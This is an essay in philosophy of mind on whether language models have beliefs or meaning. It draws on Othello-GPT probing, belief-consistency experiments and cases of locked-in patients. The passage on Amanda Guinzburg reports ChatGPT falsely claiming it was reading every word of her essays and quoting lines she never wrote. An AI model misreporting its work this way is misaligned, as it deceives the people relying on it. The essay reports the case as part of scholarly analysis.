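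So the argument begs the question against a skeptic, though it could still give someone undecided some reason to accept its conclusion. Cappelen and Dever compare the evidence to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. Jones could be innocent, but that mere possibility is no reason to think he is. Similarly, they think stories about fluent systems without minds show only that evidence can mislead. But skeptics about chatbots can point to more than a mere possibility. Engineers trained these networks to produce the kind of text that speakers produce, which could explain their fluency even if they have no minds, just as finding Jones on a stage would suggest that he was acting.

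If we accept the argument and conclude that ChatGPT intends to communicate, we still need to know what such an intention could be in a system like that. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain this.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller give up the claim that models genuinely speak. In their 2020 paper they define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, then meaning is a set *M* of pairs, one member from each:

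$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) treats understanding a sentence such as "The candle is out" as working out from the words what the speaker intends to communicate. It argues that a system trained only on text can't learn how words relate to intents, because it is given only the words, and the intents usually concern things outside language.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islanders. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to one islander in place of the other. It manages small talk, and when she describes a catapult she has invented, it gets by with vague praise. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has grabbed. The octopus has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller write that it would give itself away at this point, if she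 lived long enough to notice.

They concluded that a system trained only on text would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", in words that Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes. As a prediction about chatbots, this has not held up well. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, and Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test. (They have also read far more than two islanders would ever write to each other, including a lot about bears.)

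A chatbot might put good advice together from what people wrote, so giving good advice doesn't prove that it means anything by it. Nor does the octopus's failure to help with the bear prove that it meant nothing, because a frightened islander might also give useless advice and still mean what she typed.

Denying that chatbot text has meaning is awkward, because meaningless text can't be false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. The natural complaint is that what it told her was false. Stone and Stojnić, who discuss the case, point out that critics such as Bender, who deny that the text has meaning, would have to say instead that ChatGPT produced text that readers were liable to take as a false claim.

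They add that people also produce meaningful sentences without the matching intention. Suppose a doctor means to text her child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it by mistake to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. The doctor never meant to tell the nurse anything, but it would be odd to say that the message had no meaning and the nurse only imagined one.

A skeptic can avoid this consequence by denying only that ChatGPT told Guinzburg anything, on the grounds that telling someone something requires a speaker with intentions. The sentence on her screen could still have its usual English meaning and be false. We would then have to explain where that meaning came from.

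### Meaning borrowed from other people

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words may refer to things in the world because of where the words came from. They relied on Saul Kripke's point that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. A man who has heard only that Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, and someone who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein. Their words refer to these men because other people passed the names on to them, in a chain that goes back to the men. A model trained on people's writing might belong to the same linguistic community, and then its word "Madrid" would refer to Madrid.

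But Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to talk about the emperor. This seems to bring back the kind of mental state that the appeal to a community was supposed to avoid. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because engineers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that the intention isn't needed, since mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on.

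Slips of the tongue support Pepp's side. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat". Stone and Stojnić argue that this person has used the word "bat" despite intending to use another, so the intention can't determine which word it was. On their view, that depends on how the word was selected and the history that connects it to other people's uses. They think chatbots can meet these conditions without any mental states.

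In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history does not in general explain what it refers to. This is an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, who hold that "water" refers to H₂O, rather than to another liquid that looks just like it, because H₂O figures in the word's history. If Ostertag is right, pointing to the history of a model's words is not enough to show that they refer to anything.

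#### Libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies. A library contains many true sentences about Spain but has no beliefs about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism". On this view, a model's text gets its meaning from the human-written text it was trained on.

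An obvious objection is that libraries contain what people wrote, whereas a model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer it by starting with a much simpler program, which chooses each word by looking up what has followed the last few words in existing text. If the program has stored "the ferry leaves at noon" and "the train leaves at six", it may produce "the ferry leaves at six", which nobody wrote. This sentence still gets its meaning from the sentences that supplied its parts, and someone who relied on it might miss the ferry. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the new text of modern language models can get its meaning in a similar way.

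Whether the library comparison contradicts the claim that speech requires belief depends on what we call speech. If producing meaningful sentences is enough, then speech doesn't require belief, because the ferry program produces them. If speech means telling people things, the program doesn't speak, and the comparison doesn't contradict Davidson's premise. In either case, we can't infer that a chatbot has beliefs just because its sentences mean something. We also have no easy answer to who told Guinzburg something false, since a library doesn't vouch for its books.

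### A name that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald themselves found a harder case for the library view, which they call the novel reference problem. Language models seem able to give new names to things, including things they have just made. Suppose a chatbot draws a house out of punctuation marks, calls the left-hand window "Blick", and later writes that Blick is smaller than the door. "Window" and "door" can get their meanings from the training text, but "Blick" can't get its reference there, because that window didn't exist until the chatbot drew it.

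If a person had drawn the house, we would say she decided to call the window Blick and meant that window when she used the name again. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can save the library view only by complicating it until there is little reason to hold it. Supposing that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions gives a simpler explanation and better predictions. For an interpretationist, that is evidence that the model really has them.

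It should also have some effect on people who are unsure about interpretationism. Let *q* be how probable you think interpretationism is. Suppose that, if it is true, the naming raises the probability that the model has beliefs by *d*, and that otherwise the naming makes no difference. As long as your view of interpretationism stays the same, your overall confidence that the model has beliefs should rise by

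$$q \times d.$$

If you give interpretationism a 30% chance and *d* is 40 percentage points, your confidence should go up by 12 points. On these assumptions, a representationalist who is certain that interpretationism is false shouldn't become any more confident.

Pepp suggests a less demanding explanation, which Millière and Buckner also describe. Naming something may require only having it in mind, and Pepp thinks this might be a simpler capacity than having beliefs and intentions. A model might have this capacity because of how it processes the text it receives and produces. The model would then be more than a library, but this alone would not give it beliefs. It is not obvious, though, that a system could have a window in mind without believing anything about it.

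Alternatively, the user might give the name its reference. When she reads "the left-hand window is called Blick", she starts using the word that way, and it then has a meaning for her. But suppose she closes the page before reading that sentence, and the chatbot writes three more sentences using the name. If the user supplies the reference, these sentences are not yet about the window. If they are already about it, their reference has to come from the model or from the text it has written.

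## Text-only models tested for belief: a game board and sixteen answers

If "Blick" already refers to the window before anyone reads the sentence, something in the chatbot's computation is presumably keeping track of that window. Engineers can check for such tracking because they can record and change every number in a network as it runs. They can also ask many questions without looking inside the network, and see whether one belief would explain all the answers. Some of the clearest results from looking inside come from a small network trained on no English text.

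### A network that read only lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players, one with black discs and one with white, who take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. If Black opens at F4, the white disc on E4 is between Black's discs on F4 and D4, so it turns black. The written record of this move is just "F4", without the change at E4.

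In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such records, only to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each tile where a player can put a disc. They did not tell it the rules, or even that E4 is next to F4. The main version learned from 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, so the model had no chance to learn how to win.

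After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have memorized the answers, because there are too many possible games. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares the network to a crow that announces the next moves in a game. A listener would wonder whether the crow was keeping track of the board or had picked up some trick.

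### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues looked for the board position in the main network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They used a probe, a second and much smaller network, to predict from these numbers alone whether each tile was black, white or empty. They trained the probe on some of the recorded activations and tested it on the rest. They could check its predictions by replaying the moves.

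The best probe got 1.7% of the tiles wrong, while probes of the same kind got about 26% wrong when given activations from an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board itself. Its success would then not be evidence of what Othello-GPT represents. The comparison counts against this possibility, because an untrained network's activations also keep some information about the moves, and the probes could make little use of it.

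A simpler probe provides better evidence because less of its accuracy can come from its own computation. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up. Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of the tiles wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, the color of each disc. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, regardless of its color. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of the tiles at the best layer.

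### Changing the board

Information can be present in something without affecting what it does, just as a tree's rings record old droughts without helping the tree survive the next one. To test whether Othello-GPT used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one tile changed, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the representation, it should now predict moves that would be legal on the altered board.

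The researchers counted the network's mistakes on each altered board. If seven moves were legal, they took its top seven predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 mistakes, against 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The impossible positions are stronger evidence because none could have appeared in training.

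The researchers had to repeat the change to the activations layer by layer, because the network still had the real list of moves and partly restored the original tile at the next layer.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect more simply. If *x* is the list of activations at some layer and *d* is the direction that the probe uses to recognize "mine", they replaced *x* with

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

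where *α* sets how hard to push. This turned an opponent's tile into one's own, with an average of 0.10 mistakes.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onward, the network often identified the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. In those cases, it can't have worked the moves out from the finished board. Late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a shortcut might be good enough. Yet changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with 0.112 mistakes on average. They suggest that the network has more than one method for finding legal moves.

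### Four conditions for a belief

Othello-GPT seems to have something like Ramsey's map, and its moves mostly depend on that map. This doesn't settle whether the map is a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a language model's internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside models because the usual ways of finding out from the outside what someone believes work badly on models.

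With a person, for example, you can pay for honest forecasts. Ask a woman how likely rain is, and let *x* be the probability she announces. Pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is *p*, she can expect to earn

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2],$$

which is highest when *x* equals *p*. If she is 70% confident and says so, she can expect 79 cents. If she claims to be certain, she can expect only 70. Nobody can pay a language model like this, and it isn't clear that it would care about the money.

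| Condition | What it requires | How Othello-GPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth | Very well |
| Coherence | The states are consistent, don't change when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to "and" and "not" | Hard to test, because its vocabulary has only moves |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across different subjects | It has only one subject |
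| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Well, with some doubt about late positions |

Each condition is weak without the others. In an earlier study, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were therefore not detecting truth. Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting what most Westerners believe, because most claims on any list of well-settled facts are both true and widely believed.

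Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether large language models meet their conditions. They cite some evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that in some models the direction separating true from false statements about cities changes when the statements are negated.

Othello-GPT is an easy case in another way. The position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so the network's input already contains everything it needs to work out the position. The 20 million random games involved no physical discs. Shanahan's objection was about facts like whether a pot is full of water, which don't follow from any text. Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network trained to predict the next word can have more inside it than facts about words, but it is no evidence that text can take the place of looking.

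### Whether use in writing can stand in for use in action

Herrmann and Levinstein count a model as using a state when the state helps determine the text the model produces. In their example prompt, you are leaving the house in the rain, you don't want to get wet, and you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A good model picks the umbrella. Suppose engineers then find the state that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry, and push it toward "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state.

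Nothing happens to the model if it answers wrongly, whereas a woman who forgets what umbrellas are for gets wet. The prompt also had to supply the desire to stay dry, and that desire belongs to a character in the question, while Stalnaker's definition ties belief to the believer's own desires. Anyone who thinks belief requires acting for oneself will say that the model has only worked out what somebody else should do.

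A representationalist can reply that working out what somebody else should do also takes beliefs. A doctor advising a patient relies on her beliefs about a drug she won't be taking herself. That seems right, and it suggests that the variety of uses a belief has matters more than whether the output is a movement or a sentence. Someone who believes that the disc on E4 is black can use that belief to plan a capture, tell a friend who is winning, set the board up again after it is disturbed, or let a child win. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board only to predict the next move. Starzak and Newen required that a believer's information not be tied to one response, and by that standard Othello-GPT is more like the plover with its broken-wing display than like the jay.

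A large chatbot does better. Although all it does is write, the same stored information about umbrellas could affect a packing list, a short story or an argument about Victorian manners.

### Paris against New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for states that guide answers in two ordinary language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They count any representation that arises in response to the input as a belief, and the final answer the model gives after some written reasoning as an action. In one example, they tell the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital of France.

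They wanted to know how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were each present while the model reasoned. They took the activations from one point in the reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the *x* in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, the activations counted as containing Paris. They repeated this across the reasoning and across many layers. The Belief Dominance of an answer *b* in a piece of reasoning *g* is the share of these attempts that produced it:

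$$BD(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b).$$

Here |*g*| is the number of positions in the reasoning and *L* is the number of layers. The term *ψ* is 1 if the activations *h* at position *i* and layer *ℓ* produce the answer, and 0 otherwise.

In Gemma, the true answer led the false one by a median of 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim. The lead fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer in a harmless sentence. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the true answer trailed by 0.35. Asserting the false answer therefore had a much larger effect than mentioning it.

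Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then added activations that contained the losing answer. The model's preference between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted even if the model still gave its original answer.

These experiments show that a model's active internal states affect its answers, but it is less clear that those states are beliefs. A doctor ruling out malaria has malaria in mind without believing that the patient has it. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces the effect of passing mentions, but a model that spends a paragraph on why the user might have written "New York" would still score highly for New York.

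They also tested whether a model can tell which answer is dominant. They showed it 30 questions labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to its own scores, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. Gemma was right 39% to 48% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Llama was right 46% to 54% of the time on factual questions but close to guessing on a task about pronouns. When the researchers added the false answer's activations without changing the text of factual questions, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. This falls short of the surprise Davidson asked for, which requires noticing that one was wrong, but it suggests that the model's reports depend partly on its own states and not only on the text.

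#### Information that the model does not act on

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the use condition. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a small maze drawn in text, pick up a key and unlock a door. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but chose that direction anyway.

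They also estimated how much worse each move was than the best available one, given the position that a probe read from the model and the preferences suggested by the model's other moves. On average, this gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. But the probe's reading of the position became less precise, so a more precise representation of the maze can't explain the improvement. When the researchers swapped in reasoning from another decision, the model's move tended to follow the new text. Editing the activations directly had much less effect.

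So a probe can find information that the model fails to use, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what it finds. People also sometimes fail to act on what they believe, as when a man drives to his old office even though he hasn't forgotten that he changed jobs. Perhaps the model likewise believed there was a wall and failed to act on that belief. To say so with any confidence, we would need other occasions when the same information did guide its choices.

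### One number behind sixteen answers

Without looking inside the models, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's written answers to different questions. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

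Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. In the patient cases, one of these asked only whether to screen for the disease. Four told the model to recommend screening if the probability was above some threshold, four said how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to test a healthy one, and four offered a bet.

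Unlike the onlooker who sees a woman take an umbrella and knows nothing about her suit, Smolin and Wilder knew the stakes, because they had written them into the prompts. If missing a sick patient is *r* times as bad as a needless test, it makes sense to screen when

$$p\,r > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

When *r* is 9, the threshold is 10%. A bet that wins 9 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 otherwise has the same threshold. A model with a settled degree of belief should therefore give matching answers to all three versions.

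#### The formula and a patient

Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case the model has one hidden degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1. Its reported probabilities scatter around *z*. For decision *j*, the probability that it answers yes is given by

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

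The logit converts the scale from 0 to 1 into one that runs from minus infinity to infinity. The number *β* is always positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely, and a large *β* makes the model switch sharply from no to yes. Together *α* and *β* determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no.

One patient was a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose a model's three reports about him suggest a *z* of 0.15, whose logit is about −1.73. Suppose also that data from earlier patients give an *α* of 8.79 and a *β* of 4 for the prompt with the 10% threshold. The right-hand side is then 8.79 − 6.94 = 1.85, which corresponds to an 86% chance that the model recommends screening. If the prompt with the 20% threshold has the same *β* but an *α* of 5.55, the chance drops to 20%. An observer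 who had seen only the three reports would predict "screen" for the first prompt and "do not screen" for the second.

#### How well it worked

Smolin and Wilder tested such predictions on cases they had not used to fit the formula, predicting decisions from reports and reports from decisions. They measured concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases that the model treated differently. Guessing scores 0.5, and predictions for the strong models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the strong models' answers (R²).

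Weaker models did much worse. Their answers rose only loosely with *z* and also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. In the strongest models this effect largely disappeared. Allowing for a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, as we would expect if a single degree of belief determined the answers.

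Smolin and Wilder also had two of the models reason about a case several times before asking for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that beliefs might belong to a single conversation, although predictions from one stretch of reasoning to another still did better than chance.

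#### Decisions that nobody carried out

The "decisions" were all written answers, so the test measures whether one kind of writing predicts another. When a model declined to screen the 70-year-old man, it wrote a line beginning with "Choice:" that no clinic received. Nobody paid out on the bets, and the model was only asked to imagine the Werewolf vote.

The models were also told to give their reasoning first. A model could therefore write that the risk was about 15%, note that this is more than 10%, and choose accordingly. That would make the match between reports and decisions less remarkable, but it would not fully explain it, because the prompts were separate and the model had to arrive at about the same figure each time.

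A simple risk calculator would do so perfectly, by computing one number for each patient and comparing it with 13 thresholds. It would score better than any language model, yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Dennett, who accepted that a good chess machine has beliefs, might have said that the calculator has one very thin belief. Language models have a wider range than the calculator. The same network made judgments about patients, werewolves and survey experiments, and for the strongest models, a formula fitted in two of these domains still predicted answers in the third.

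Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist would find it hard to do both, though, if written choices count as behavior.

### The objection that internal states need behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that anyone can find beliefs by checking a model's internal states against a list of conditions. They discuss Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions and the work on Othello-GPT. They mainly worry that a state could meet all four conditions and still be what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and build every argument on it, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, has to be consistent, and may well be accurate.

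We tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer stops treating her client as innocent when he asks to borrow her car. To find that out we have to watch her in more than one setting, and Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too crude to do the same job. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover flight. (A swallow's might have made the point better.)

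The same worry applies to the model that answered "New York". Some of the prompts instructed it to treat the user's claims as authoritative, and a model following that instruction would accept the claim for the sake of the task.

The objection is weaker against the experiments that changed Othello-GPT's board, because they measured success by what the network predicted next. Smolin and Wilder's results also partly answer it. They varied the stakes from 2 to 1 up to 19 to 1, and in the strongest models the same *z* predicted the choices throughout. If a model had merely been accepting that a patient was ill, we would expect *z* to shift with the stakes. But the stakes were hypothetical, and a model that was good at describing a consistent person would also pass this test.

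Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's environment and count its replies and any tool use as behavior, so they don't require a body. Their argument is mostly about the evidential question, since they hold that we need to see behavior in varied settings before we can tell which state we have found.

On a stronger version, which answers the constitutive question, an internal state is a belief only because of what it disposes its owner to do. Suppose an engineer lets Othello-GPT compute the board and pauses it just before it produces a move. It would have produced one if she had let it run, so the disposition is still there, as it is in the man tied to the chair. Now suppose she removes the last layers. A probe would still find the same board, but the network could no longer use it to produce a move. On the stronger version, this board is no longer even a candidate for belief,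 while a representationalist may say that the network still has its map and has lost only the means of using it.

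## Patients who cannot move: belief without present action

Some strokes and nerve diseases leave the brain working but stop its signals from reaching the muscles. This is roughly what the engineer did to Othello-GPT when she removed its last layers. In locked-in syndrome, the damage is usually to the pons, a part of the brainstem that those signals pass through. The person is awake and aware, and can usually still blink and move their eyes up and down. After a stroke in 1995, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

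Bauby could still act by blinking, so his case shows only that a person can have beliefs while moving very little. In the complete form of the syndrome, the eye muscles are paralyzed too. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that this prevents doctors from even detecting that the person is conscious. The complete form can also develop late in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

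The simplest evidence that people can have beliefs while unable to move comes from surgery. Drayson, in *Intentional action and the post-coma patient*, describes patients who are given one drug to make them unconscious and another to paralyze their muscles. If the first drug wears off too soon, the patient is fully conscious but unable to signal, and can describe the experience afterwards. A woman who remembers hearing the surgeon ask for a clamp surely believed at the time that she was having an operation. It would be very odd to say she acquired this belief only when her muscles started working again.

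### Tennis and the rooms of a house

Other patients are never able to report anything afterwards. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman with a severe brain injury from a traffic accident five months earlier. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes, sleep and wake but do nothing that looks purposeful. A recorded voice told her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home, for 30 seconds at a time, with 30 seconds of rest after each.

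In 12 healthy volunteers, the tennis instruction activated a brain area involved in planning movements, and the house instruction activated areas involved in navigation. The woman's brain activity was statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words fade within a few seconds, while the patient's lasted the full 30 seconds and stopped when the voice told her to rest. They also ran a sensible control, though with only one healthy volunteer, who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything and showed no sustained activity in those areas.

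In *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, Nachev and Hacker (2010) object more generally that much the same motor areas become active whatever movement a person makes, and that the scan barely differs when the person holds a movement back. Brain activity can help us decide which of two things someone is doing if we already know they are doing one of them, but nobody knew whether this patient was doing anything.

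A study that Martin Monti and colleagues published in 2010 goes some way toward answering this. They tested 54 patients with severe brain injuries, and five produced the right activity on command. They then put questions to one of the five, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He was to imagine tennis for one answer and the house for the other, and the cue to begin was just the word "answer". Five of his six replies were correct, and on the sixth question the scanner picked up almost nothing. Someone tossing a coin would get five readable answers right with a probability of

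$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%.$$

The man's response is better evidence of belief than the woman's in the first experiment, because it depended on what he took his father's name to be. The woman had to understand the tennis instruction to follow it, but nothing in her response depended on what she took to be true.

#### How common this is

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centers. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) did so in a scanner or on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. About half of the 60 had shown some other sign of awareness, such as tracking things with their eyes.

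The tests also missed many patients. Among the 112 who did respond visibly, only 38% produced the expected brain activity, perhaps because keeping up a mental task for several minutes is harder than squeezing a hand once. So a patient who fails the test may still understand everything.

The 25% figure is uncertain, however. It ranged from 2% to 45% between centers, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently, and agreement between the scanner and the EEG was hardly better than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the patients' awareness may fluctuate or that the two methods may measure different things. The philosophical point needs only a few clear cases, so it would hold even if the figure were much too high or too low.

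### Spelling one letter a minute

The clearest case would be a completely locked-in person who could communicate their thoughts. In 2017, in one of the first reports of such communication, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues said that four such patients had answered yes-or-no questions through a cap that measured blood oxygen in the brain. The computer scientist Martin Spüler reanalyzed the data and found no evidence that they had. In 2019 the German Research Foundation concluded that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct, and the journal later retracted the paper. Birbaumer contested the misconduct finding.

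Both men also worked on a later study, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), so readers may want to treat it with some caution, but its evidence is of a different kind. Surgeons implanted two small grids of electrodes in the brain of a man with ALS who could no longer control his eye movements reliably. The team first asked him to move his hand, tongue or foot, or to imagine moving them, and found no consistent signal. On day 86 they began using software that turned the firing rate of a few nerve cells into a tone, and he learned to raise the tone for yes and lower it for no. From day 106 he could spell by choosing from letters that a synthesized voice offered him.

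In the training sessions just before spelling, the patient matched the target tone in 86.6% of 5,700 trials. The team first asked him to copy words, and he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. Three people independently rated what he spelled after that and found it intelligible on 44 of the 107 days when he used the speller. He spelled about one character a minute.

Many of the messages were about his care, such as how high his head should be. He also asked for goulash soup and a beer, which had to be given through his feeding tube, and invited his four-year-old son to watch *Robin Hood* with him. He sometimes wrote in English, knowing that two of the experimenters were not native German speakers, so he had evidently kept track of who was in the room and what they would understand.

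After earlier failures to communicate with such patients, some researchers had suggested that total paralysis might eventually stop a person from forming intentions, because nothing the person tried would have any effect. If so, thinking would need action to sustain it, even if action were not part of what thinking is. The man's messages count against even this weaker dependence, at least for him.

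### Children who have hardly ever moved

People in these conditions plainly believe things, so belief does not require being able to move now. Someone who thinks belief depends on action can reply that all of them had moved before. The man with ALS had opened fridges for years, and perhaps his beliefs about fridges get their content from that experience.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy provide a partial test of this reply. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Type 1, the most severe of the common forms, begins in the first six months of life. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 children with type 1, aged 3 to 11. Ten had never been able to hold up their heads. To test their reasoning, an examiner showed each child a pattern with a piece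 missing and pointed to six possible pieces in turn. The child signaled yes or no with whatever they could still move, such as their eyes or eyebrows.

Their median IQ on this test was 120, where 100 is average, and the ten most severely affected children did as well as the rest. The two oldest scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a movement test, but 110 on the intelligence test. Thirteen children also completed a grammar test, in which they picked the picture that matched a spoken sentence, and their median score was in the middle of the normal range.

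These results probably overstate the abilities of the group as a whole, because Zappa and colleagues left out children who had no clear way to signal yes and no. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with type 1 who had cognitive problems. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (2026) reports that cognitive development is associated with hand skills in children who have received the newer treatments. Using their hands may help children learn, or a milder case of the disease may be better for both cognition and hand skills.

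But even if action helps, a child who has never crawled or built a tower of bricks can evidently form plenty of beliefs. So if belief requires a history of action, that history need not include reaching for things or walking around them. A defender of this requirement could still say that the children have acted with their eyes, since a child who looks toward a voice does something and sees the result. Nobody has found a person who lacked even this ability from birth and could later answer questions.

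### Blocked or gone?

Dispositionalists can try to treat a paralyzed person like the man tied to the chair, who is still disposed to run from the fire although the ropes stop him. But on the simplest analysis of dispositions, which *Extended Intelligence* (2022) discusses, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would respond in a certain way to a certain event. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a wire that can conduct electricity but loses that ability as soon as anyone connects it to a battery. It would not conduct if connected, so on the simplest analysis it has no disposition to conduct, even though it is as good a conductor as any other wire until it is connected.

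Martin's wire loses its disposition when it is tested. A drinking glass packed in foam is a better comparison for the man in the chair, because the glass stays fragile. The foam would protect it in a fall, but it would break if it were dropped without the foam.

Paralysis fits this model less well. The ropes and the foam are outside the man and the glass, whereas ALS destroys nerve cells that are part of the person. If someone melted the glass and recast it as a thick block, we would say it had stopped being fragile. A strict behaviorist might similarly have to say that a man whose motor nerves have died is no longer disposed to go to the fridge, and so no longer believes there is beer in it, which is absurd.

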